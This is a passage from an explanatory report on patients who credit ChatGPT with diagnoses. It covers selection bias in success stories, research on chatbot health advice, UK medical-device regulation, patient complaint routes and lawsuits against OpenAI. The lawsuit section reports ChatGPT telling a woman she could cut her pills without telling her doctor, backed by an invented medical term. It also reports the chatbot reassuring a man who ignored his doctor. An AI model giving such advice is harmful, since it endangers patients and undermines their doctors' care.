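News outlets outside Britain have published many stories like Tesoriere's, in which a patient credits a chatbot with finding an illness that doctors had missed. Most are probably broadly true, but they don't show how often a chatbot helps, because hardly anyone reports the conversations that didn't help.

### Similar cases outside Britain

In February 2024, Lauren Bannon noticed that her little fingers would not bend in the morning and at night. A specialist diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis, which she doubted, and that September she developed severe stomach pain. She asked ChatGPT what could mimic rheumatoid arthritis. It suggested Hashimoto's disease, in which the immune system attacks the thyroid gland, and told her to ask for a thyroid antibody test, according to OpenAI's *When answers ran out, she asked ChatGPT* (2026). Her doctor resisted because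 her other thyroid results were normal, but she insisted. Her antibody level was about six times normal, a scan then found two lumps in her neck, and a biopsy showed cancer. ChatGPT's main contribution was to suggest the antibody test, though it had suggested Hashimoto's rather than cancer.

Marly Garnreiter, a 27-year-old from Paris, had night sweats, itchy skin and weight loss around the time her father died of cancer. She put them down to anxiety and grief without any doctor suggesting it. According to Tyla, ChatGPT told her she probably had blood cancer, but she ignored it. About a year later she went to her GP with constant chest pain, and a scan and a biopsy led to a diagnosis of Hodgkin lymphoma. ChatGPT had been roughly right, but it played no part in the diagnosis.

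Bethany Crystal, who runs a consulting business in New York, woke from a nap with red spots all over her legs. According to ChatGPT, she needed immediate evaluation for a possible bleeding risk. Doctors diagnosed immune thrombocytopenic purpura, an autoimmune disorder that can cause a shortage of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. Michigan Public reports that she thinks she might not have reached the emergency room in time if ChatGPT's advice had been less insistent. It is unclear whether ChatGPT identified the disease or only prompted her to seek urgent care.

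An American boy called Alex saw 17 doctors in three years about pain, headaches and a left foot that he dragged. In 2023 his mother, Courtney, typed the notes from his MRI scans into ChatGPT line by line and added that he would not sit cross-legged. ChatGPT suggested tethered cord syndrome, in which the spinal cord is stuck to the tissue around it and stretches abnormally. She took this suggestion to a new neurosurgeon, who looked at his MRI images and saw the problem at once, according to TODAY's *A boy saw 17 doctors over 3 years for chronic pain*. His case is better documented than Tesoriere's in one respect, because the neurosurgeon, Holly Gilmer, spoke to TODAY and later appeared with his mother on a medical journal's podcast, NEJM AI Grand Rounds, in the episode *Partners in Diagnosis* (2024).

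### Why successes are easy to find

Each week, 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health. If only one in ten million of them had a striking success, there would be 23 such stories a week, or about 1,200 a year. There would be just as many if ChatGPT gave everyone else good advice as if it misled half of them, so the stories hardly help show whether chatbots improve diagnosis on average or make it worse.

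The number of published stories depends as much on what reaches the news as on what happens to patients. Suppose, using invented figures, that chatbots cause 230 serious harms and 23 striking successes a week, and that one success in five reaches the news but only one harm in a hundred. Readers would see about five successes and two harms a week, and would naturally think that success was more common. There are reasons to expect such a gap. A patient with a confirmed diagnosis knows that the suggestion was right and often wants to help others in the same position. Someone who asks her GP about a rare disease and tests negative has nothing newsworthy to report. A patient whom a chatbot wrongly reassured may have died, or may never connect her late diagnosis with that conversation.

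Dramatic harm does reach the news, as with Warren Tierney and Bowen Wan, and doctors occasionally publish a case, such as the stroke warning in *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024). But *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) points out that most accounts of how chatbot advice has affected people's health appear only in news reports or on social media. These accounts are therefore no better than the success stories for estimating a rate. A wrong but harmless suggestion is probably much more common than either a harmful one or a success, and almost nobody reports it.

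A conversation that counts as a success can still contain mostly wrong answers. Patty Costello, a researcher in Idaho, had suffered bouts of nausea, diarrhoea and fatigue for more than a decade when ChatGPT gave her nine possible diagnoses. An allergist agreed with one of them, mast cell activation syndrome, in which immune cells set off allergic reactions with no clear trigger. Costello estimates that medication has made her about 80% better. The other eight suggestions were presumably wrong.

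Her story comes from The New York Times' *Doctors couldn't help them. They rolled the dice with AI* (2026). The newspaper had asked people how they used AI for their health, and hundreds replied. People with remarkable stories were more likely to answer, and the article warns that Costello's experience isn't the norm. It also reports that many of the successes came from people with medical expertise. One was Caroline Gamwell, a physical therapist in Denver whose symptoms had been attributed to anxiety when she was 17 and later to fibromyalgia. She described them to ChatGPT in precise medical terms, asked for ten possible diagnoses and used her training to reject many of them. One of those she kept, a blood vessel disease called pelvic congestion syndrome, proved right, and surgery ended her symptoms. She doubted that many other users could have judged the list as she did.

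Some reported successes may be wrong diagnoses. In a Reddit post that was widely shared and set off a wave of similar stories, a user with more than ten years of unexplained symptoms credited ChatGPT with tracing them to a variant of the MTHFR gene. The Daily Dot's *My doctor was super shocked* reports that the user had learned of the variant through the testing company Function Health and has since deleted the post. According to The Decoder, the user estimated that 7% to 12% of people have this variant. If that is right, most people with the variant don't have such an illness, so finding it in someone who is ill is weak evidence that it is the cause. The user took supplements and felt much better within months, and the doctor reportedly agreed with the explanation, but long-running symptoms often ease for a while whatever the patient does.

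The same person can also get both good and bad advice from AI. In Stuff's *An AI chatbot saved my life*, a writer with what seemed to be stubborn flu says AI nudged them towards a GP but also sent them "down a very wrong path" that was nearly fatal. An interviewer who asked only about the good advice would have heard another success story.

### How a story spreads

News agencies also skew which cases get published. SWNS, credited in the Tesoriere coverage, and Kennedy News and Media, which supplied Bannon's story, sell interviews and pictures to newspapers and websites. Few editors would buy an interview with a woman whose chatbot was wrong but did her no harm.

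Tesoriere's story started with a patient and a family appeal for a wheelchair, though it is unclear whether the appeal attracted the agency or the other way round. In April 2026, LADbible and Her.ie ran the agency's interview, and Herbert covered the case for BBC Wales. The Brazilian newspaper Tribuna de Minas uploaded the picture for its version in September. Someone who read about a Welsh teacher in April and an unnamed woman with a rare disease in September could easily count two patients.

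Bannon's story followed a similar route through the American press and changed along the way. OpenAI's version gives her doctors' diagnosis as seronegative rheumatoid arthritis, a recognised form of the disease in which the usual antibody tests are negative. Fox News' *AI has put medicine in 'hyper speed,' Dr. Marc Siegel says* reports that doctors told her she had rheumatoid arthritis "despite testing negative for the condition", which makes the diagnosis sound like an obvious blunder. The specialist may still have been wrong, but the negative tests did not contradict the diagnosis. TRT Balkan's *How ChatGPT helped one woman uncover a hidden cancer*, a rewrite for readers in south-eastern Europe, says doctors "dismissed her symptoms", although they had given her a diagnosis and, in OpenAI's version, offered her treatment for it.

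A headline about Alex left out his neurosurgeon even sooner. TODAY published his story on 11 September 2023, and by the next day People magazine had a headline in which the boy "Finally Receives Correct Diagnosis from ChatGPT", according to the source list at Epocrates, a reference service for doctors.

OpenAI publishes such stories itself, including its version of Bannon's in February 2026 and two more on consecutive days that August. *How ChatGPT helped Ben and Ashley Thompson advocate for their son Jack* (2026) describes parents in Tennessee who used ChatGPT to recognise that their son needed an urgent scan, after which doctors found a tumour on his optic nerves. *How ChatGPT helped Jason Aten recognize a medical emergency* (2026) is about a journalist in Michigan who had been short of breath for months. ChatGPT mentioned heart failure among other serious possibilities and told him to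 see a doctor right away, and an ultrasound scan confirmed that he had heart failure.

These accounts may well be accurate, and Aten's includes details that weaken the case for ChatGPT, such as the fact that his wife, a nurse, had already urged him to take his symptoms seriously. But they are promotional material, published in the same series as an article on how ChatGPT helped a security guard become a project manager. OpenAI also has the conversations that went badly, though it usually can't know what the patient's doctors found afterwards.

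### Whether the diagnosis would have come anyway

A chatbot caused a diagnosis only if the diagnosis would have come later, or not at all, without it. A chatbot can name the right disease without causing the diagnosis, and vice versa.

| Patient | Did the chatbot name the disease? | Did its reply lead to the diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|
| Phoebe Tesoriere | Yes, probably among several | Probably |
| Lauren Bannon | Not the cancer | Probably |
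| Marly Garnreiter | Yes, in broad terms | No |
| Bethany Crystal | Unknown | It probably saved some time |
| Alex | Yes | Probably |
| Jason Aten | Yes, among several | Possibly, but his wife was already worried |

Bannon believes that her cancer would have spread if she hadn't asked ChatGPT. OpenAI's article quotes no doctor on this. Many thyroid cancers grow slowly, though hers had an aggressive mutation, and she might have noticed a lump herself months or years later. It is also unclear whether her thyroid had anything to do with her stiff fingers or her stomach pain. If it didn't, ChatGPT suggested a wrong explanation for her symptoms and the tests that followed found the cancer by luck. She would still have good reason to be grateful, but her case would be poor evidence that a chatbot can diagnose illness.

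Alex's condition was already visible on his scans, so a doctor who checked them for it could have diagnosed him earlier. ChatGPT suggested the condition to his mother. Without that suggestion, the next specialist might have spotted it within a month, or nobody might have for years. Crystal would probably have gone to hospital soon anyway as her bleeding disorder got worse, so ChatGPT may have saved her only hours or days, though that can matter when platelets are very low. Garnreiter could have started treatment up to a year sooner if she had taken ChatGPT's warning to a doctor.

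The evidence that ChatGPT made a difference is fairly strong in Tesoriere's case. A hospital had just sent her home with a psychological explanation, and none of the accounts mentions a plan to test her genes. She might still have reached the right specialist after another seizure or through a different GP. An earlier diagnosis could not change the course of her disease, but it gave doctors a reason to stop treating her as a mental health patient.

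Patients also tend to try a chatbot late in the search, when doctors have ruled out the common causes and gathered a lot of information. Courtney had MRI notes to type in, Costello mentioned tests that had shown inflammation, and Tesoriere listed reflexes that somebody must have examined. ChatGPT got the credit for diagnoses that depended partly on those doctors' work.

The closest thing to an estimate of the time saved comes from Sarah Diekman, an American doctor who specialises in disorders such as POTS, in which the heart races when a person stands up. She has been the first to diagnose some patients who had been ill for 50 years. Patients who identified POTS with a chatbot now come to her within months of their first symptoms, according to an August 2026 Wall Street Journal report republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima.

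This is encouraging, but the comparison is biased in favour of chatbots. Doctors only named POTS in 1993, so someone who fell ill in the 1970s couldn't have been diagnosed quickly. Many more doctors and patients have also heard of it since the Covid pandemic. And a specialist doesn't see people with POTS whose chatbot suggested something else. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's second most senior executive until July 2026 and still a part-time adviser, told the Journal that today's tools would have shortened her nine-month wait for a POTS diagnosis. She may be right, but she has a conflict of interest.

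### What one case can establish

One confirmed diagnosis is enough to show that a chatbot can help a patient with a rare disease. Tesoriere's diagnosis, confirmed by a genetic test, shows this if ChatGPT suggested HSP before any doctor did, regardless of what ChatGPT told the other 230 million people that week.

A single case can also reveal a failure of care, which is why hospitals investigate individual accidents. If a tethered cord was visible on Alex's scans, somebody should find out why none of the earlier doctors reported it, however accurate ChatGPT is on average. Courtney complained that each specialist dealt only with their own area and "nobody connects the dots". Margie Smith, a 70-year-old from North Carolina, told The New York Times much the same after seeing an allergist, three lung specialists, an ear, nose and throat doctor and a cardiologist. She concluded, with the help of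 Anthropic's chatbot Claude and a Facebook group, that she had long Covid. Stories selected like this can't show how common the problem is, but a problem that recurs in them is worth investigating.

But a late diagnosis does not always mean doctors failed. Bannon's doctor had a sensible reason to resist the antibody test, and nobody, including ChatGPT, was looking for cancer.

### Counting successes and failures together

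To find out whether chatbots improve diagnosis overall, researchers have to count the failures too. No public registry appears to enrol patients when they ask a chatbot about their symptoms and follow them until they are diagnosed.

The OECD's register of AI incidents lists good and bad outcomes together. Four days after adding an entry on Tesoriere, the OECD added *AI Chatbots Frequently Misdiagnose Medical Cases, Study Finds* (2026), about research at the American hospital group Mass General Brigham. Chatbots in that research got over 80% of diagnoses wrong when they had incomplete information. But the OECD compiles the register from news reports, so it has the same gaps as the news. The register also gives one patient's story the same kind of entry as a study of many cases.

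In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) studied health conversations without selecting them by outcome. They paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete chat histories, and found 15,555 conversations about health. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade the replies for safety from 1 to 7, and scored each conversation by its worst reply. The median was 6, so most of the advice was judged safe. But between 20.6% and 26.3% of conversations, depending on the country, scored 3 or below, which the researchers counted as high risk. For questions about symptoms or existing conditions, the range was 33% to 48%.

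When Gemini's input also included what the user had revealed in earlier chats, the share of conversations it rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, because advice that suits a healthy adult can be dangerous for someone with an ulcer or an eating disorder. The share also rose with newer models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, though people may have asked the newer ones harder questions.

Gemini graded these conversations, not a doctor. One of the two researchers read a sample and could explain what was wrong in all 128 that Gemini had rated high risk, but this is a weak check because the researcher already knew the rating. The grades also measure risk, not what happened to the users, and the study did not grade benefit. If ChatGPT had correctly suggested a rare disease to one of these users, the study would have recorded only that the reply was safe.

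Studies in which specialists use AI have clearer results, because the researchers know how many cases they tried. Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI used an OpenAI model to re-examine 376 unsolved rare-disease cases, and its leads resulted in confirmed diagnoses for 18 patients (4.8%), TechInformed reports. ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026) says the researchers reviewed the genetic data of 18 patients, which makes it sound as if the model helped in every case. Some of those 18 might also have been diagnosed if specialists had re-examined their data without AI, because geneticists keep linking new genes to diseases.

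In another study, two language models worked on 90 cases from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American programme for patients whose illness other doctors can't explain. One model found the right diagnosis in 12 cases (13.3%) and the other in nine (10.0%), compared with five (5.6%) for doctors' earlier reviews of the records, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The better model missed the diagnosis in 78 cases.

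Neither study involved patients typing in their own symptoms at home. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, found that research on that kind of self-diagnosis relies largely on what people say they would do rather than on what they do.

A study of the benefit would have to enrol patients before anyone knew whether they would find a diagnosis. Researchers could recruit people who had seen a doctor several times about the same unexplained symptoms and randomly give half of them a chatbot and help turning its reply into a one-page summary for their GP. The other half would get their usual care. Many of them would use ChatGPT anyway, which would make any benefit look smaller than it was. After at least two years, doctors who didn't know which group each patient had been in would check the records. They would need to count wrong diagnoses,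 unnecessary tests and missed emergencies as well as correct diagnoses, and measure how long the correct ones took.

Such a trial would have to be very large. Suppose 1% of the patients have a serious disease their doctors have missed, and the chatbot raises the share of these patients who are correctly diagnosed within a year from 30% to 50%. With 5,000 patients in each group, that means 25 diagnoses instead of 15, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers would need about 31,000 patients in total for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If they recruited at specialist clinics where 10% of patients had a missed disease, about 3,000 would be enough.

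It would be cheaper to ask patients to record every suggestion a chatbot gives them on the day they receive it, and to link those suggestions, with their consent, to their NHS records. This would show how many patients take a wrong suggestion to their GP for each one who, like Tesoriere, takes a right one. Without a comparison group, it could not show whether chatbots speed up diagnosis.

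## Who is responsible for a chatbot's health advice

If a GP wrongly tells a patient that her symptoms are harmless, she can complain to the practice and then to an ombudsman. She can also report the doctor to the General Medical Council, which can stop doctors from practising. None of these bodies handles complaints about ChatGPT. British law regulates health software mainly according to what its maker says it is for, and OpenAI says ChatGPT is not for diagnosis or treatment.

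### When software becomes a medical device

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the rules on medical devices, which cover software as well as scanners and pacemakers. A program is a medical device if its maker intends people to use it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The regulations define this "intended purpose" by the labelling, instructions and promotional material, so what the program can do matters much less.

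MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance on software that listens to consultations and writes notes for the doctor, gives examples of how this works:

| Software | What the maker says | Medical device? |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises a consultation | It saves the doctor paperwork | No |
| Summarises a consultation in the same way | It "guides diagnosis and treatment planning" | Yes |
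| Summarises a consultation and offers "insights" that suggest diagnoses | The insights do not replace normal diagnosis | Yes |
| Suggests diagnoses from the doctor's dictation and test results | The doctor should review them | Yes |
| Reproduces a medical textbook on screen | It is for reference | No |

The first two programs are identical, and one counts as a device only because of its advertising. A maker can't rely on a disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" to avoid that classification if it makes or implies medical claims elsewhere, for example on its website.

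The MHRA had already considered chatbots in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), a short statement that mentions ChatGPT. The agency wrote that language models are "unlikely to qualify" as medical devices if developers intend them only for general purposes and make no medical claims. Models that developers adapt for medicine or promote for medical use probably qualify.

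ChatGPT fitted the first description well in March 2023. Since then OpenAI has launched ChatGPT Health and published promotional stories about patients whom ChatGPT helped towards a diagnosis of cancer or heart failure. Many readers of those stories would conclude that ChatGPT is good at working out what is wrong with them. Under the 2026 guidance, makers should consider what a reasonable user would expect from the way they present a product. But the guidance also says that users' misuse does not by itself give a product a new purpose, and OpenAI could argue that its stories show people learning enough to go to a doctor. Ordinary ChatGPT is probably still outside the rules. The argument for excluding ChatGPT Health is weaker, because OpenAI designed it for health questions.

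In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, about doctors who use ChatGPT. Tallon replied that intended use was the crucial point, according to the transcript of the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Innovation in the NHS* (2026). He said that people would use language models outside their intended purpose, and that the agency would then have to make sure ChatGPT was not marketed for medical use in Britain. The MHRA does not appear to have said publicly whether OpenAI has marketed it that way.

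Intended purpose is an awkward test for a language model because the model can produce a diagnosis even if its maker doesn't want it to. In its 2026 guidance, the MHRA accepts that products built on such models sometimes work outside their intended purpose, even when no user has prompted them to, and expects makers to design them to stay within it. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* records a workshop the agency held on the topic in February 2026.

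Even if ChatGPT became a medical device, an independent body might not have to test it. The rules sort devices into four classes by risk. Makers of devices in Class IIa or above need a certificate from an approved body, usually a private company that checks devices. The MHRA does not approve devices itself, though Tallon wants it to have that power and says the government plans to legislate. Makers of devices in Class I, the lowest-risk class, generally declare for themselves that their devices meet the rules. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up in 2025, found that many AI products are in Class I and that some may need more oversight, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

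### What OpenAI says ChatGPT is for

OpenAI states in its terms that its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. The company uses the same wording for ChatGPT Health, and Team Consulting's *Regulation by design* (2026) interprets this as a way to market the feature as a wellness tool. OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, also forbid people to use ChatGPT to provide personalised medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. That rule seems aimed mostly at people who advise others, since OpenAI encourages users to ask about their own health.

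The terms are hard to reconcile with the product. If a user gives ChatGPT Health her blood results and asks why she is tired, a useful reply will mention possible causes. OpenAI can call this information rather than diagnosis, and a GP would still have to confirm any cause. But the user may not notice the difference, especially if the reply discusses her own results.

ChatGPT Health can draw on medical records and on data from Apple's Health app and other fitness and diet apps. At the launch, OpenAI said it kept health conversations separate from other chats and did not use them to train its main models. The connection to medical records worked only with American healthcare providers.

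At launch, OpenAI did not offer the feature in the United Kingdom, Switzerland or the European Economic Area. It made the feature much more widely available later in 2026, but it is unclear whether people in Britain could use it by December. Either way, they can paste a hospital letter or test result into ordinary ChatGPT, as Courtney did with her son's scan notes. This may be less private, because OpenAI can use ordinary conversations for training unless the user turns that setting off.

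### Whether to regulate chatbots as devices

In October 2023 a group of digital health and regulatory specialists argued that language models become medical devices once they take part in medical decisions. Their argument appears in *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices* (2023), on the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) website. A Hamburg law firm took a similar view in an open letter to the German regulator. According to Clifford Chance's *Is ChatGPT a medical device?* (2023), the firm wrote that ChatGPT gave precise answers to individual diagnostic questions and recommended particular medicines. Both arguments are based on what chatbots do, rather than on their makers' claims as in the British test.

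The best reason to treat chatbots as medical devices is that the MHRA would then require OpenAI to show that ChatGPT is safe and works as intended under normal conditions of use. That would mean members of the public describing their own symptoms, which is where the Oxford volunteers did badly, so a high score on published cases would not be enough. OpenAI would also have to report serious incidents to the regulator, and the public would depend less on newspapers to learn about them.

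Others are more worried about losing access. Philip Crilly of Kingston University argues that chatbots let patients ask how general health advice applies to their own circumstances, which a leaflet can't do. He adds, in *Written evidence from Dr Philip Crilly*, that health professionals are still essential for judging the evidence and making sure patients interpret it safely. Tallon warned the Lords committee that slow approval could push doctors towards unregulated products, and patients could react the same way. If OpenAI responded to new rules by making ChatGPT refuse questions about symptoms, British users could switch to a less careful chatbot or, like Tesoriere before she asked ChatGPT, have no new idea to take to a GP.

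A compromise would be to regulate features such as ChatGPT Health but not general chatbots. This would fit the law, since a health feature has a much clearer purpose. But people could still ask the unregulated chatbot the same questions, and OpenAI would have a reason to avoid building health features with better safeguards.

The National Commission did not settle this when it reported in September 2026. It recommended updating the definition of a medical device to make clearer when AI products are covered, which could bring some chatbots under the rules or confirm that they are exempt. Its other proposals, as described in MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), include:

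- a staged approval, compared to a learner driver's L-plates, in which a new model works under close supervision before it gets fuller authorisation
- continuous monitoring of AI devices after they are in use
- a way for the public to look up safety information about a particular device, including any incidents
- stronger powers for the MHRA to act against unsafe products

HTN reports that these powers would include fines. Most of the proposals concern AI used by the NHS. The Commission's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) says the public is enthusiastic about AI but wants reassurance that somebody remains accountable. In workshops in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York, 78 people made accuracy their top priority and considered human oversight essential. A person using ChatGPT at home gets that oversight only if she takes the answer to a doctor.

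The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). That day the agency also invited companies to apply for the third phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing ways to regulate medical AI. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) says this phase will focus on monitoring devices already in use. Accepting the recommendations did not change the law, so at the end of 2026 a chatbot's legal status still depended on its intended purpose.

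### What the doctor still has to do

The GMC expects doctors to assess patients properly, taking account of their history and views, and to arrange further advice or tests where necessary. A chatbot's suggestion does not create a new legal duty, so a GP does not have to order a test just because ChatGPT named a disease. But if the patient's symptoms and examination make HSP plausible, the GP should act on them, even if the chatbot suggested it first.

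Under GMC guidance, when a patient asks for something the doctor thinks is wrong for her, the doctor should explore why she wants it. A doctor who still disagrees should explain why and discuss other options, including a second opinion. So a doctor who rejects a suggestion from ChatGPT should give a medical reason, such as "your reflexes are normal, and this disease would have changed them", rather than just say "we don't take advice from ChatGPT". The patient can then ask another doctor whether the reason is a good one. It also helps if the GP records the suggestion and the reason in the notes so that the next doctor can reconsider both.

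A GP who refers the patient should describe the symptoms and findings in the letter, because a specialist can judge "stiff legs and a limp since childhood" much more easily than "the patient's chatbot suggests HSP".

Doctors and hospitals are also responsible for the accuracy of their records. Under data protection law, a patient can ask them to correct inaccurate information, and they normally have a month to respond. She usually can't have a wrong diagnosis deleted. If a doctor believed in 2022 that she had anxiety, the note accurately records that opinion, even if it was mistaken. The record should also make clear that later findings disproved the diagnosis.

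For Tesoriere, an entry saying that doctors considered anxiety and later confirmed HSP would be much safer than one listing only "anxiety" as a current condition. A patient in her position may have to ask both her GP practice and the hospital for this change, because each keeps its own records. She should also ask the hospital to correct any instruction based on the old diagnosis, such as the letter that Tesoriere says told staff to treat her as a mental health patient.

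### Second opinions and complaints

NHS patients have no legal right to a second opinion, but they can ask for one and doctors rarely refuse. The simplest way is to see another GP at the same practice. A patient who has already seen a specialist can ask that specialist or her GP to refer her to another, though she may have to wait again. Patients in England can usually choose the hospital for a first outpatient appointment, but patients in Wales do not have the same legal right, so someone in Cardiff may have less say in whom she sees next.

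Martha's Rule lets hospital patients in England and their families request an urgent review by a different team if the patient is getting worse. It would be of little use to someone whose illness develops over years. Under Jess's Rule, GPs should think again, but the rule does not entitle patients to another doctor's opinion.

A patient in Wales who is unhappy with her care can complain to the GP practice or the local health board, normally within 12 months of the problem or of learning about it. If the reply does not satisfy her, she can go to the Public Services Ombudsman for Wales. Llais, a public body that represents patients, gives free help with complaints. Cardiff and Vale University Health Board invited Tesoriere to contact its Concerns Team, which is the first stage of this process.

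In England, a woman whose doctor missed a diagnosis would complain to the practice or hospital, or to the NHS body that pays for its services, and then to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman. The ombudsman can recommend an apology, changes to the service or a payment. The General Medical Council deals with doctors whose conduct or competence may put patients at risk, and a single missed diagnosis is often not serious enough for it to act.

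A patient seeking substantial compensation usually has to bring a legal claim, normally within three years of the harm or of finding out about it. She has to show that her care fell below a reasonable standard and that this harmed her. Proving harm would be difficult in a case like Tesoriere's, because no treatment could have slowed her disease, although unnecessary treatment or avoidable distress could also count.

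### Lawsuits against OpenAI

Two American cases made public in October 2026 could help decide whether OpenAI is responsible for medical advice from ChatGPT. In one, David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington, alleges that the chatbot gave him unlicensed medical advice in breach of California law. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reports his claims that it helped him choose medicines, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. He went into hospital with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he began consulting it.

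California bars people without a licence from diagnosing or treating patients. Lawmakers had people in mind, so a court may have to decide whether a company can break such a law through software. OpenAI can point out that its terms rule out medical use, but Rosenthal can answer that telling someone which drug to take, and how much, is medical advice whatever the terms say. He was already seeking help with his mental health when he used ChatGPT, so he will also have to show that its replies made him worse.

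The parents of Bowen Wan, the Seattle woman who died after reducing her epilepsy medicine, filed the other case on 27 October. In *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports that Wan asked ChatGPT whether they could cut up pills without telling her doctor. It replied "yes, you can absolutely do that" and claimed that some doctors tolerated "self-initiated dosage adjustment". Several medical professionals told The New York Times they had never heard the term.

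If the quotation is accurate, that reply is very hard to describe as general information. But Wan wrote in Chinese, so the English quotation is a translation, and this exchange seems to have been about an antidepressant rather than her epilepsy medicine. Her parents will need to connect ChatGPT's advice on the epilepsy medicine to her death.

Both cases are probably still at their opening stage as of early December 2026, and OpenAI has probably not yet presented its full defence. In court the company may well point to its terms and to how it trains its products, as it did after the bromide poisoning. That defence would be weaker against Wan's parents if the jury saw ChatGPT agree to hide a change of dose from her doctor.

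A British patient could not rely on California's licensing law in the same way, and English courts do not seem to have decided a comparable case. In *The ChatBot will see you now*, the barrister Harry Lambert asks whether Britain's product liability statutes suit a product like ChatGPT Health, or whether judges will have to develop the law themselves. It is uncertain whether software supplied online counts as a product under the main statute, the Consumer Protection Act 1987.

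The other possibility is a negligence claim, which doctors can often defend by showing that a responsible body of doctors would have done the same. Lambert's article, published by the barristers' chambers Outer Temple, cites a 2017 case in which the judge distinguished treatment decisions, which involve weighing risks and benefits, from "pure diagnosis", which is either right or wrong. Lambert argues that if ChatGPT Health misread a clear laboratory result, OpenAI might struggle to defend the error as an accepted quirk of language models.

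This argument works better for a misread blood test than for a list of possible diseases. A list of seven wrong conditions and one right one is not clearly a wrong diagnosis, and neither is a list that leaves out a very rare disease. The patient would also have to show that OpenAI owed her a duty of care and that it was reasonable to rely on the reply. OpenAI's disclaimers would help it on both points but might not protect it completely, because British consumer law does not let a business use its terms to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence.

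### Advice for British patients who use chatbots

British health bodies do not seem to have agreed on advice for people who ask general chatbots about symptoms. Even when a chatbot's reply is reassuring, the NHS's usual instructions still apply, which are to call 999 or go to an emergency department if life may be in danger, use NHS 111 for urgent problems that are not emergencies, and see a GP about symptoms that persist.

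Henrietta Hughes, a GP who is England's Patient Safety Commissioner and was the Commission's deputy chair, said patients wanted AI to support clinicians rather than replace them, and wanted clear accountability when something goes wrong. The Royal College of GPs also wants AI to have a supporting role. Under that approach, a patient would take a chatbot's list of diseases to a doctor before changing any treatment.

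Patients can report a faulty medical device to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme, which the Commission wants to improve. But the scheme covers medical products, so a report that ChatGPT had dismissed the signs of a stroke might fall outside it. The patient could complain to OpenAI, but unless ChatGPT counts as a device, British device rules don't require the company to investigate or tell the regulator.
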